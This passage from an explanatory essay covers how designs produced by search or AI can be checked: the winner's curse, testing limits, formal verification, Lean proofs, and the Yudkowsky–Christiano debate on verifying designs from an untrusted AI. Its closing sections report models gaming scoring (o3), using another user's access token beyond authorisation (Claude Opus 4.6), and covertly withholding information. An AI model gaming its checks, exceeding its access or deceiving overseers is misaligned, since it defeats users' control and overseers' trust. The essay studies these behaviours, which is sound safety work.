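Bugs can be worse than these random errors. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it a score of 10, although its true quality is no better than average. A search of 1,000 candidates has about a 10% chance of including one. A search of a million will include about 100, and one of them will almost certainly win. The winner's true quality will be 0 on average, so the larger search produces a much worse design.

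Smith and Winkler propose correcting each score for the evaluator's likely error. In the first row of the table, that means halving every score. This makes the forecast unbiased but doesn't change the winner, because all the scores shrink by the same proportion. The winner can change if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose an unusual design scores 5 with a typical error of 2, and a conventional one scores 4 with a typical error of 0.5. By the formula, their expected qualities are 1 and 3.2, so the conventional design is the better choice.

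The right correction also depends on what the estimate is for. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that uncorrected estimates can work well for choosing an option, even though they overstate the value of the one chosen.

A second simulator can help here too, but only if its errors differ from the first's. With 1,000 candidates, averaging the scores of two simulators with independent errors reduces the shortfall from 2.29 to 1.32. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the shortfall is still 2.2. Two surrogate models trained on the same data could easily have errors that strongly correlated.

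The simplest remedy is to test the finalists again. If the new test's errors are independent of the first test's, the winner from the first row of the table will score 2.29 on average, which is its true quality. The lower score doesn't mean the design has deteriorated. Running the same simulator again will usually just repeat the same error. If engineers retest 20 finalists and choose the one with the best new score, that score is again likely to be too high, so they need another test before they publish a figure.

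Retesting finalists leaves fewer tests for new candidates. If a laboratory can run 100 tests and keeps 20 of them for finalists, it can consider only 80 candidates. In this model, having fewer candidates lowers the winner's average quality only from 1.77 to 1.72, and the second round of tests can more than make up for that loss by correcting the ranking.

Researchers often skip this step. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed ten years of papers in the journal *Management Science* and counted 53 that were open to this bias because they used a model to judge the policies they had chosen. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025), by contrast, Wang, Pau and colleagues made predictions before running experiments on the Lausanne tokamak, so the predictions couldn't benefit from later selection.

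### Do newer models avoid these mistakes?

Cases that Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026 suggest that language models don't always ignore obvious loopholes, even though they know far more about what people want than an evolutionary algorithm does. In one case, researchers used a language model's judgements of progress in the dungeon game *NetHack* to train a program to reach a character called the Oracle. The program succeeded in 40% of attempts, which was unprecedented.

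But the program had usually stayed on the first level and eaten a mould that causes hallucinations. The monsters then kept changing their appearance until one looked like the Oracle, which counted as success because the scorer checked only appearance. Earlier programs hadn't found this flaw. The researchers thought their program found it because the language model's guidance had made it better at exploring. If so, a better search can expose faults in a score that had seemed safe.

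In another case, one model wrote programming puzzles and a language model evaluated them by identifying the skills each puzzle required. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model added comments listing skills that the code didn't need, and the evaluator repeated them. The researchers solved the problem by hiding the comments from the evaluator. Engineers who use a language model to review designs could similarly give it the drawings without the designer's explanation, but it would then miss the honest reason for an odd-looking part.

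These cases show that newer models still make such mistakes, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 cases from 90 submissions and called them a "greatest hits" collection, and Dharna and colleagues also selected their 26. Neither collection counts the searches in which nothing strange happened. But many cases also go unreported, because researchers often fix the bug and run the search again.

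To measure the rate of exploited flaws, an independent group could choose 200 design projects before their searches begin and examine every winning design. If it found none, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%, provided the examiners could recognise such flaws.

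## How can a design be checked when nobody can follow how it works?

Finding a good design can take far more work than checking one. FunSearch needed about a million attempts to find its record collection of 512 cards for the puzzle based on Set, but a laptop can check the collection in under a second. Any two cards determine the third card that would complete a forbidden group of three, so the laptop works out that card for each of the 130,816 pairs and confirms that it isn't in the collection. This check doesn't require knowing how FunSearch found the cards or why they avoid the forbidden groups.

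Computer scientists use the term NP for problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, and most believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. But whether checking is easy depends on the claim. It is easy to check that one collection of cards follows a rule, and much harder to check that an aircraft's controls will never jam, because that claim covers everything that might happen to the aircraft. It can also be hard to check that no better design exists, which is why performance bounds are so useful in optics.

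### What testing can establish

Engineers can test a design without knowing anything about how it works. If it fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that a design's failure rate is below about 1%, because a design with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such 300-trial tests. The same rule gives the 1.5% limit for 200 design projects in the previous section.

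The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and that somebody would notice a failure. A million trials of Thompson's tone detector in a warm laboratory would not show how it behaves in a cold one.

The rule also means that testing alone cannot demonstrate extreme safety. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

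Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough. One program that the two NASA researchers discuss failed on 98% of its inputs after its developers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the same target. At ten tests a second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Testing is much more practical for a system that rarely receives input. Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day, if testers can try ten inputs a second. An aircraft's control system, however, may process ten or more inputs every second.

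### Proving that a circuit is correct

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. Random tests can easily miss a rare fault. Early versions of Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to about one in nine billion random divisions, so engineers would have needed about 27 billion random tests to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. The fault cost Intel $475 million, and the company went on to use formal verification much more.

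Equivalence checking is a kind of formal verification that proves two circuits always give the same output. One is the new design, and the other is a simple version that serves as the specification. For an adder, the simple version works like addition on paper, starting from the right. At each position it adds a bit from each number, a and b, and the carry c from the previous position. It passes on a carry if at least two of the three bits are 1:

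$$(a \wedge b) \vee (a \wedge c) \vee (b \wedge c).$$

The new design might calculate the carry differently:

$$(a \wedge b) \vee \big(c \wedge (a \oplus b)\big).$$

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ⊕ means "one but not both". Three bits have only eight combinations, and the formulas agree on all of them. If the circuits also calculate the sum bit correctly, then whenever they agree on the carry into a position, they agree on its sum bit and the carry into the next position. The first carry is zero in both circuits, so they agree at all 64 positions. The proof takes 64 × 8 = 512 small checks and covers all 2^128 pairs.

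Fast adders don't pass the carry along one position at a time, so their parts don't line up as neatly with the simple version. The software looks for points inside the two circuits that seem to match, proves that they do, and uses each match to prove others. A logic solver then searches for an input that would make the outputs differ. The circuits are equivalent if the solver proves that no such input exists. Any input it does find gives engineers an example of the fault. Some circuits, especially multipliers, may have too few matching points for the solver to finish in a reasonable time.

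This works however the circuit was designed, so it works for the circuits that OpenAI's model rewrote for AMD. Nobody has to read the proof either. In 2016 three computer scientists used a solver to settle a question about colouring whole numbers, and a program could check every step of the proof, which took up 200 terabytes and was too long for a person to read.

People still have to decide what the circuit should do. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a security flaw that affected most modern processors. The processors calculated the right results, but a malicious program could discover another program's secrets by measuring how quickly the memory responded. The specifications defined the results but not the timing, so even a proof that the processors met them would have missed the flaw.

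A specification is usually much shorter than the design, which makes it easier for people to check. An adder's specification fits on one line. For anything more complicated, engineers can look for gaps in the specification by trying to invent a bad design that meets every requirement.

The design also has to be suitable for proof. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system with it in mind. They also say that nobody can accurately analyse a system's reliability unless few of its components interact and the interactions are simple. An unrestricted search can easily produce a design with many complicated interactions. Ordinary equivalence checking can't verify Thompson's circuit because the circuit depends on voltages and electrical effects that digital logic leaves out. Engineers can limit a search to designs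 that their software can verify, but they may lose some performance, as they do when they add manufacturing rules.

### Mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. They show how much a machine check can add when few people can follow an argument. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

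OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs also have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third do. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had released ten results, all with complete Lean proofs, according to Quartz (2026).

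For the other results, readers depend on OpenAI's own checks and on experts with the time to go through the papers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after the release because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

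Confidence falls further when one unchecked result relies on another. A 62-page paper in the release concerns whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the paper depends on two other new results that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three arguments independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right, and the conclusion therefore properly proved, is only 73%.

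A Lean proof leaves much less room for doubt, but people still have to check some things. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a proof can assume extra axioms or use the placeholder "sorry" to skip a step. A command in Lean reveals extra axioms, and people can search the code for skipped steps. It is harder to check that the statement in Lean matches the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's release.

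Sometimes this check takes very little reading. One of the most important results limits where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers, can equal zero. The paper is 199 pages long, but the statement of the result in Lean is only nine lines and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake.

A machine-checked proof confirms the theorem, not the paper that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot produced a correct proof with the right factors, so the Lean check did not validate the original argument.

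Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one step, the paper claims a stronger bound than the Lean code proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

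Engineers can also go wrong by verifying one version of a design and building another. A proof about a chip's RTL code applies to the finished layout only if further checks show that each step from code to layout preserved the circuit's behavior. A model's explanation of a verified circuit may still be wrong.

A theorem with a Lean proof deserves great confidence once experts have read its formal statement. Until then, the proof is valid but may not prove what the title claims. An unformalised result should count as provisional until experts have checked it, whether it came from a machine or a person. Quanta Magazine reports that the start-up Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers when it formalised a famous classification in algebra.

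### Checking physical designs

A proof can't show that a factory will build a device correctly or that the simulator includes everything important. A second simulator helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's, and even people who work separately tend to make similar errors. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

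Suppose three versions of a program vote once a second, and each is wrong once in a million votes. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in about one hour in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that if the errors aren't independent, the chance of a wrong majority in an hour could be as high as 1%.

Prototypes test the simulator as well as the design, especially if engineers write down their predictions first. Starting with a small prototype limits the damage if it fails, but it won't behave exactly like the full-size design. To test a floating wind turbine's foundation at one-fiftieth of its size, engineers slow the water by a factor of about 7 so that gravity has the right effect on the waves. Friction within the water is then about 350 times too strong relative to the water's momentum. The model is therefore a good guide to how the foundation will move in waves, but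 a poorer guide to the drag on it.

Engineers can also keep a device within limits that they understand. Suppose a trained controller fills a tank in which the water can rise by at most 2 centimetres a second, and a separate cut-off valve takes 5 seconds to close, so the water can rise by at most 10 centimetres while it closes. If the valve starts to close whenever the water comes within 15 centimetres of the rim, the tank can't overflow, whatever the controller does. Engineers have to trust the sensor and the valve, but they don't have to understand the controller. This works only if they can detect danger in time and the system has a safe state they can put it into. That is harder to arrange for an aircraft in flight than for a tank, because the aircraft can't simply stop.

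Monitoring a product in use can reveal problems that are too rare for tests to find. If a medicine seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including anyone the medicine harms. Some people still come to harm before anyone notices the problem, and monitoring is useful only if the manufacturer can repair or withdraw the product.

### How industries accept designs

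Aviation regulators generally interpret their rules to mean that failures that would destroy an airliner must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Since nobody can test this directly, manufacturers measure how often individual parts fail, duplicate the important ones, and calculate how often the duplicates would fail together. They also have to show that the structure can withstand, for at least three seconds, 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. A loading test works equally well whether an engineer or a program designed the wing.

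Software is harder to check. *DO-178C*, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace the most critical code back to its requirements and test it thoroughly, which would be hard if nobody could follow the code. But the standard doesn't require a code-writing tool to be approved if people fully verify its output, so in principle an AI could write the code.

Other standards also avoid relying on statistics alone. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from facts such as the rate at which developers find bugs, on the grounds that the available methods don't give results "in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

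A medicine can win approval even if nobody knows how it works. Developers test it in the laboratory and usually in animals, then in a few dozen people, then in a few hundred, and often in several thousand. In 2025 researchers reported encouraging results for rentosertib, a lung disease drug that Insilico Medicine designed with generative AI. The trial had only 71 patients, some of whom took a placebo. By the 3/n rule, it couldn't rule out a serious side effect in one patient in 25. The drug has to pass the same larger trials as any other.

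For most chips, customers rather than a regulator decide whether to accept a design. Manufacturers verify the design before fabrication, as the Jalapeño team did with standard sign-off software, then test every chip for manufacturing faults. They also check how long chips last. Commonly, 231 chips from three batches must run for 1,000 hours at 125 degrees Celsius without a failure. Heat speeds up ageing, so under a common assumption this test is equivalent to about 18 million combined hours of operation at 55 degrees. If no chip fails, the failure rate at that temperature is probably below one per 6 million hours of operation.

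Recent rules about AI mostly concern AI inside a product or AI that produces evidence about one. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI models that help show whether a medicine is safe and effective, but explicitly excluded the use of AI to discover drugs. In November 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency proposed detailed guidance on whether AI in aviation equipment can be trusted. Regulators have good reason to concentrate on these uses, because trials can expose a bad molecule whatever its origin, while an AI model that replaces part of a trial could hide the problem.

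### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to AI systems that act in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes giving such a system a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model predicts how the system's actions will affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The paper argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as the makers of critical infrastructure do.

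Engineers could ask for the same thing from a program that designs physical devices. They would check the world model and the specification, and a computer would check the proof. One good model could be used for thousands of designs, so it would be worth testing thoroughly.

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only to the extent that the model and the measurements put into it are correct. Nobody has a model that can predict everything a new molecule will do in a human body, let alone how a society will respond to a new technology. Writing the specification is also hard, because "harmful" has no precise definition in terms of atoms.

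Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to include everything. It can use cautious assumptions instead. The reasoning about the tank, for example, needs only the fastest possible rise in the water and the time the valve takes to close. This is a good answer where a few reliable limits are enough to establish safety, but not where nobody knows the limits. A precise guarantee can then be misleading. If a proof puts the chance of failure at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the real risk could be close to 1%.

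### Designs that nobody can take back

The hardest designs to check are those that can reproduce themselves or change an ecosystem. In 1935 Australia imported about 100 cane toads and bred them to control beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and now number an estimated 200 million.

Biologists can test more carefully today. In 2021 researchers reported that a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, had wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within a year. Cage tests are a useful step, but cages have no predators or seasons, and few of the species that wild mosquitoes meet. Organisms also mutate, so after many generations they may differ from the ones researchers tested.

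The 3/n rule is of little help here because a release that spreads across a continent is a single trial, and nobody can restore the continent to repeat it. Monitoring might not reveal a problem until it is too late to stop it.

| Design | Formal proof | Simulation | Tests before use | Limits and monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic circuit | Can cover every input, for whatever the specification includes | Accurate but can cover only some inputs | The manufacturer can test every copy | Customers can usually replace a faulty chip |
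| Photonic part | Can sometimes show how close the design is to the best possible | Accurate physics, but small manufacturing errors matter | The manufacturer can measure every copy | Engineers can control the temperature and replace the part |
| Protein | None for its effects in the body | Useful for its shape, much weaker for side effects | Laboratory tests, then trials in people if it is a medicine | Doctors can watch for side effects and stop treatment |
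| Self-replicating or ecological system | None for its effects in the wild | Weak, because nobody can list everything it will meet | Sealed laboratories and cages, which leave out most of the wild | Monitoring may work, but recall may be impossible |

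## Can a design be trusted if the AI that made it may not be?

So far, every bad design has been an accident. Thompson's tone detector failed in a cold laboratory because of a weakness nobody had chosen. Some researchers worry that an AI with aims of its own could produce a design that serves those aims. Ordinary tests would then be weaker evidence. For instance, the 3/n rule for estimating a failure rate assumes that nobody chose where the fault would lie.

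### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives a long list of reasons to expect that AI much more capable than people will kill everyone. His usual example of what such an AI could do is to design molecular machines that copy themselves. Several points on the list combine into an argument about designs:

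1. The designs that matter most are ones that people could not produce themselves.
2. An AI that produces such a design uses facts about the world that people don't know.
3. People therefore can't work out everything the design will do by studying it.
4. The AI may have aims that conflict with people's, and may choose the design to serve them.
5. If the design is powerful enough, one mistake leaves nobody to try again.
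6. So inspecting the design does not make it safe to build.

The first premise is about preventing an AI catastrophe, not engineering in general. Yudkowsky expects that about two years after one group can build an AI that could destroy the world, five others will be able to. The first group would therefore have to use its AI to stop the others, which he calls a pivotal act. He thinks no existing plan would do this, so the AI would have to find one that people couldn't. Someone who only wants a lighter turbine foundation doesn't need to accept this premise.

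For the second and third premises, he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they have never heard of. They could build one and feel the cold air, but they would learn only about the effect they were looking for.

Refrigerators provide a real example. Around 1930, American chemists introduced refrigerants called CFCs, which were safer than the older ones because they didn't burn or poison people. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. The chemists had meant no harm, and inspecting a refrigerator would not have revealed the problem. But CFCs also show that the fifth premise does not always hold, since governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use and later phased them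 out.

The step from the second premise to the third is weaker than it looks. Nobody knew how to build FunSearch's collection of 512 cards, yet a laptop can confirm that it follows the rules. People usually need to rule out only the effects that would hurt them, rather than predict everything a design will do. Sometimes they can do this without understanding the design, but not always.

The fourth premise depends on how developers make AI. Training adjusts a model until its behaviour scores well, and Yudkowsky argues that developers have no general way to choose or check the aims behind that behaviour. An AI with unwanted aims might behave well during tests because it expected better opportunities to pursue them later. Yudkowsky asks for less than certainty about safety, and writes that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

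The fifth premise rules out the usual remedy of building something, watching it fail and improving it. He also points out that developers can't train an AI on a million failed attempts at nanotechnology, because they would cost too much. Developers would have to train it on cheaper, safer tasks and hope that both its skill and its good behaviour carried over to nanotechnology.

### Christiano's reply

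Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what people intend. He agrees with much of the list, including that there is a good chance powerful AI will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) rejects the claim that people couldn't check an AI's proposals. He writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

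People can often test things they could not have created themselves. A customer can measure a graphics chip's speed without being able to design one, and a physicist who could not have invented general relativity can compare its predictions with the orbit of Mercury.

Christiano also doubts that people will face an AI's first dangerous design with no experience of its earlier work. Training rewards impressive results, so a system that held back would tend to lose out to one that used its full abilities. He therefore expects other AIs to do slightly less impressive things before any AI can design molecular machines. He thinks early systems will learn skills on small tasks with quick feedback and combine those skills to tackle large projects, which gives people many chances to learn from mistakes. Developers could also train AI systems to find convincing objections to one another's proposals.

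Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate instead of checking each other honestly. Christiano answers that developers can select systems for how well they compete, regardless of what the systems might gain by cooperating. Either could be right about very advanced AI. For current systems, researchers can measure how often one model catches another's mistakes.

He acknowledges that his reply has limits. In a footnote, he accepts that an AI could interfere with sensors in ways that people wouldn't recognise even after examining the proposed actions for a very long time. He also accepts that some bad actions may have no effects that people can understand for many years, as was the case with CFCs, which involved no AI.

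### Wentworth's rejoinder

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that verification isn't easier than generation in general. His example is a computer program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a single word will do. But Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no method can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

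Wentworth argues that the usual comparison with NP problems doesn't help, because it covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Turing's result concerns a checker that has to judge every program submitted to it, but engineers can insist on designs they know how to judge. Someone who needs a program that halts can ask for one with a proof that it does, and reject any program whose proof is missing or too hard to check. Similarly, a customer who needs a shelf that holds 20 kilograms can refuse one that might just hold that much and ask for one that clearly holds 40.

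Wentworth replies that checking is harder when the designer wants to mislead the checker, because the checker has to deal with every possible flaw, while the designer needs only one that the checker misses. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error.

A defender of Christiano can answer that checkers may have help too. A fault in a large program may be hard to find, but others can usually confirm it once somebody points it out. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, makes this point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If one language model writes a lot of code and a second points out possible bugs, a person can judge each suggestion much more easily than they could find the bugs alone.

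This helps with the faults that the second model reports, but it doesn't show that there are no others. Adding more reviewers helps less if they share blind spots, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, and an untrustworthy designer might produce the faults they all miss more often than chance would. Even honest mistakes can go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error.

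Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he suggests that Christiano believes verification is easy in some absolute sense, which is a stronger claim than that it is easier than generation. If Wentworth believed this too, it would make sense to him to leave AI safety research to AI. He doesn't believe it, because he thinks some of the properties that matter most are hard to check, even in ordinary products. For example, a keyboard can pass every test in the shop and still hurt its owner's wrists two years later.

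Checking a design can be easier than producing it by hand and still not be easy enough, and this difference matters more as AI gets cheaper. Suppose checking a design costs a tenth of what it once cost people to produce it. If AI makes production 1,000 times cheaper, checking will cost 100 times as much as production. The cost of checking hasn't changed, but a company that can afford to produce a design may no longer be willing to pay to check it.

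Wentworth is right that no general law makes designs easy to check. Christiano's side offers the better practical advice, which is to ask for designs whose important properties people can check. That advice fails only when no such design will do the job, or when a competitor builds an uncheckable one first.

### Drexler's design services

Drexler, whose early books made molecular manufacturing famous, doesn't think engineers need an AI with broad aims to design it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes dividing advanced AI into services with limited tasks, and uses engineering design as an example.

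One part of the system talks to the customer and turns a rough wish into a description. Another turns that description into a technical specification, going back to the customer when something is unclear. The core then generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, much as evolutionary algorithms do, and stores useful results in a library for later projects. Before anyone builds the finished designs, other systems screen them and compare them with competing designs. Experience with the built products improves the next round of designs.

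None of these parts has the job of changing the world to suit its own goals. Drexler adds that work unrelated to the task wastes computing power, so developers who select efficient systems will tend to eliminate it. He regards human oversight as part of good design, since people have to say what they want.

He also worries about how a system presents its proposals. Suppose developers reward it for the results that follow its advice. Its expected score for recommending a design is then

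$$P(\text{people build it}) \times V,$$

where $V$ is the average value of the design if people do build it. A design worth 10 points with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 4. By exaggerating the benefits, the system could raise the chance to 90% and earn 9, although the design would be no better. Drexler suggests scoring the advice by $V$ alone. The exaggeration then gains nothing, because the chance that people follow the advice no longer affects the score.

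This rule is useful to anyone who trains a design system, but it depends on a trustworthy estimate of $V$ and doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's fourth premise. Selection for efficiency removes behaviour that wastes resources during training. An unwanted aim that makes no difference during training uses almost no resources, so selection may not remove it. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on this point, at least for capable enough systems. He writes that AIs with very different motivations could all score well in training.

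Limited tasks still help, because an AI with a bad aim can do less harm if it only receives a specification and returns a drawing. Comparing designs helps too. If three services each propose a water filter and one filter is much harder to check than the others, engineers can reject it even if it has the best score. Drexler warns that competition may favour services whose advice is appealing instead of good, and that these services could help somebody build the kind of AI agent he wants to avoid. People could choose the arrangement he describes, or they could give one AI the whole project.

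### A small circuit and a plastic-eating microbe

Suppose an AI that nobody trusts designs a small circuit that has to count how many of its 16 input wires are on and give the total on 5 output wires. The circuit has no memory, so earlier inputs can't affect later answers. There are 65,536 possible combinations of inputs, and a machine that tests a million combinations a second can check all of them on each finished copy in less than a tenth of a second.

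The specification must also limit the circuit's delay and power use, because a list of correct answers doesn't cover either. Engineers can measure both, and can allow only standard gates so that the circuit ages like any other. After that, it hardly matters whether the design came from a careful engineer, a random search or an AI working against the customer, because its source doesn't change the measurements.

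Yudkowsky could accept all this, because his argument concerns designs that could change the balance of power in the world, and a circuit that counts to 16 is not such a design. A complete processor is also much harder to check than one of its small circuits, as Spectre showed.

Now suppose the same AI designs a microbe that eats plastic waste in the sea and makes copies of itself. The customer wants it to remove the plastic and do no harm, but nobody can turn "no harm" into a complete list of tests. Tests in sealed tanks would have the same gaps as the cage tests of gene drives.

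There is also little time to respond once the microbe escapes. If it doubles every day, one gram becomes about a tonne in 20 days, and monitors who first notice it then have ten days before it reaches about 1,000 tonnes. Food would eventually run out or predators would adapt, but the designer's customers can't be sure when.

Christiano's reply is of limited help with the microbe. A second AI might warn that the microbe also attacks the coating on fishing nets, and a laboratory could check that in a week. But checking any number of such warnings would not establish that the microbe is harmless. Yudkowsky's conclusion looks right for this design, and it would be nearly as strong if the designer were an honest biologist. The AI's possible aims make it more likely that the microbe is harmful.

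The customer can still send the design back, as with the program that might not halt. The AI could instead propose an enzyme that a factory makes in batches and uses in closed tanks on land. Biologists could test what it does to plastic, and operators could stop adding it if something went wrong. The enzyme would clean up much less plastic than a successful microbe, but for most engineering that sacrifice is worth making. Yudkowsky would object that a race between AI developers may not leave people free to choose the slower option. His argument then depends as much on politics as on the difficulty of checking.

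### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No experiment has tested the whole argument, because nobody has an AI that can design self-copying molecular machines. Some of its premises are easier to study, especially the one about aims.

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had exploited faults in the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered no every time. A model's account of its own behaviour isn't fully reliable. Evolutionary algorithms also exploit scoring faults, but in o3's case, ignorance of what people want seems a poor explanation.

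Developers have also reported models going beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes a test in which the model had to tag a reviewer on a piece of code but wasn't logged in. It searched for and found another user's access token, and used that instead of asking its own user to log in. This is good evidence that a model may ignore limits to finish a task, but much weaker evidence for a lasting hidden aim, since the model was still trying to do what the user had asked.

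In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research looked for covert behaviour more directly, using scenarios designed to tempt the models into it. o3 withheld or distorted relevant information in 13% of runs, and in 0.4% after training meant to prevent this. But the training also made the models more likely to remark that they might be in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. This is a small example of the difficulty Yudkowsky describes, that good behaviour can have more than one explanation.

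The evidence is mixed on whether people can check the results. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts appeared much faster than experts could read them, but many came with Lean proofs, which support Christiano's view for at least part of mathematics. In protein design, progress has come in steps that laboratories could measure, from binders to enzymes that cut other proteins. This fits Christiano's expectation that less impressive systems will come first, though the steps may not stay small.

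These findings make the fourth premise more plausible than it was in 2022, at least in the mild form that a capable model may knowingly do something its users don't want. They provide little evidence about the fifth. Engineers could measure nearly all the designs that have reached a laboratory or a factory, and could replace them if they failed.

### Why an adjoint solver is different

The adjoint method doesn't raise this worry. A solver that designs a light splitter models light and silicon, but not engineers, inspections or what will happen to the device afterwards. If engineers later test the splitter in a new way, the solver can't have tailored the design to that test.

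An evolutionary algorithm can still produce a bad design, because any strong search may exploit a fault in its simulator, as Karl Sims's virtual creatures did. But if engineers use a second simulator only at the end, the search has no information about it and can't have shaped the design to pass that check. The usual remedies for accidents therefore work. A protein-design model such as RFdiffusion is similar in this respect, because it learned from the positions of amino acids and generates new ones. People could use it to do harm, but that is a concern about the users rather than the model.

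Language models are different because they learn from text that covers people, laboratories and the ways engineers test things. How much that matters depends on the job. In Agentic Architect, a simulator outside the model's control determines which of the model's changes survive. Separate software also checked the circuits that OpenAI's model rewrote for AMD. These arrangements resemble Drexler's services. Engineers can rely on the separate checks without knowing the model's aims, as long as the checks cover what matters.

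Architect Labs describes a less reassuring arrangement for its Redwood chip, in which the same AI system designed the logic and verified it. Nothing suggests that the system acted dishonestly. But a customer who doubted the system's design would also doubt its verification, and would want someone else to repeat the verification with other tools.

A narrow optimiser also loses some of its advantage when an AI agent runs it, as in the design of the floating turbine foundation. The optimiser solves whatever equations it is given, so an agent could get a bad design from even a trustworthy optimiser by giving it the wrong goal or leaving out a load. Engineers who want to rely on the optimiser should therefore read the goal, loads and limits themselves. For a foundation, these are far shorter than the calculations that follow.
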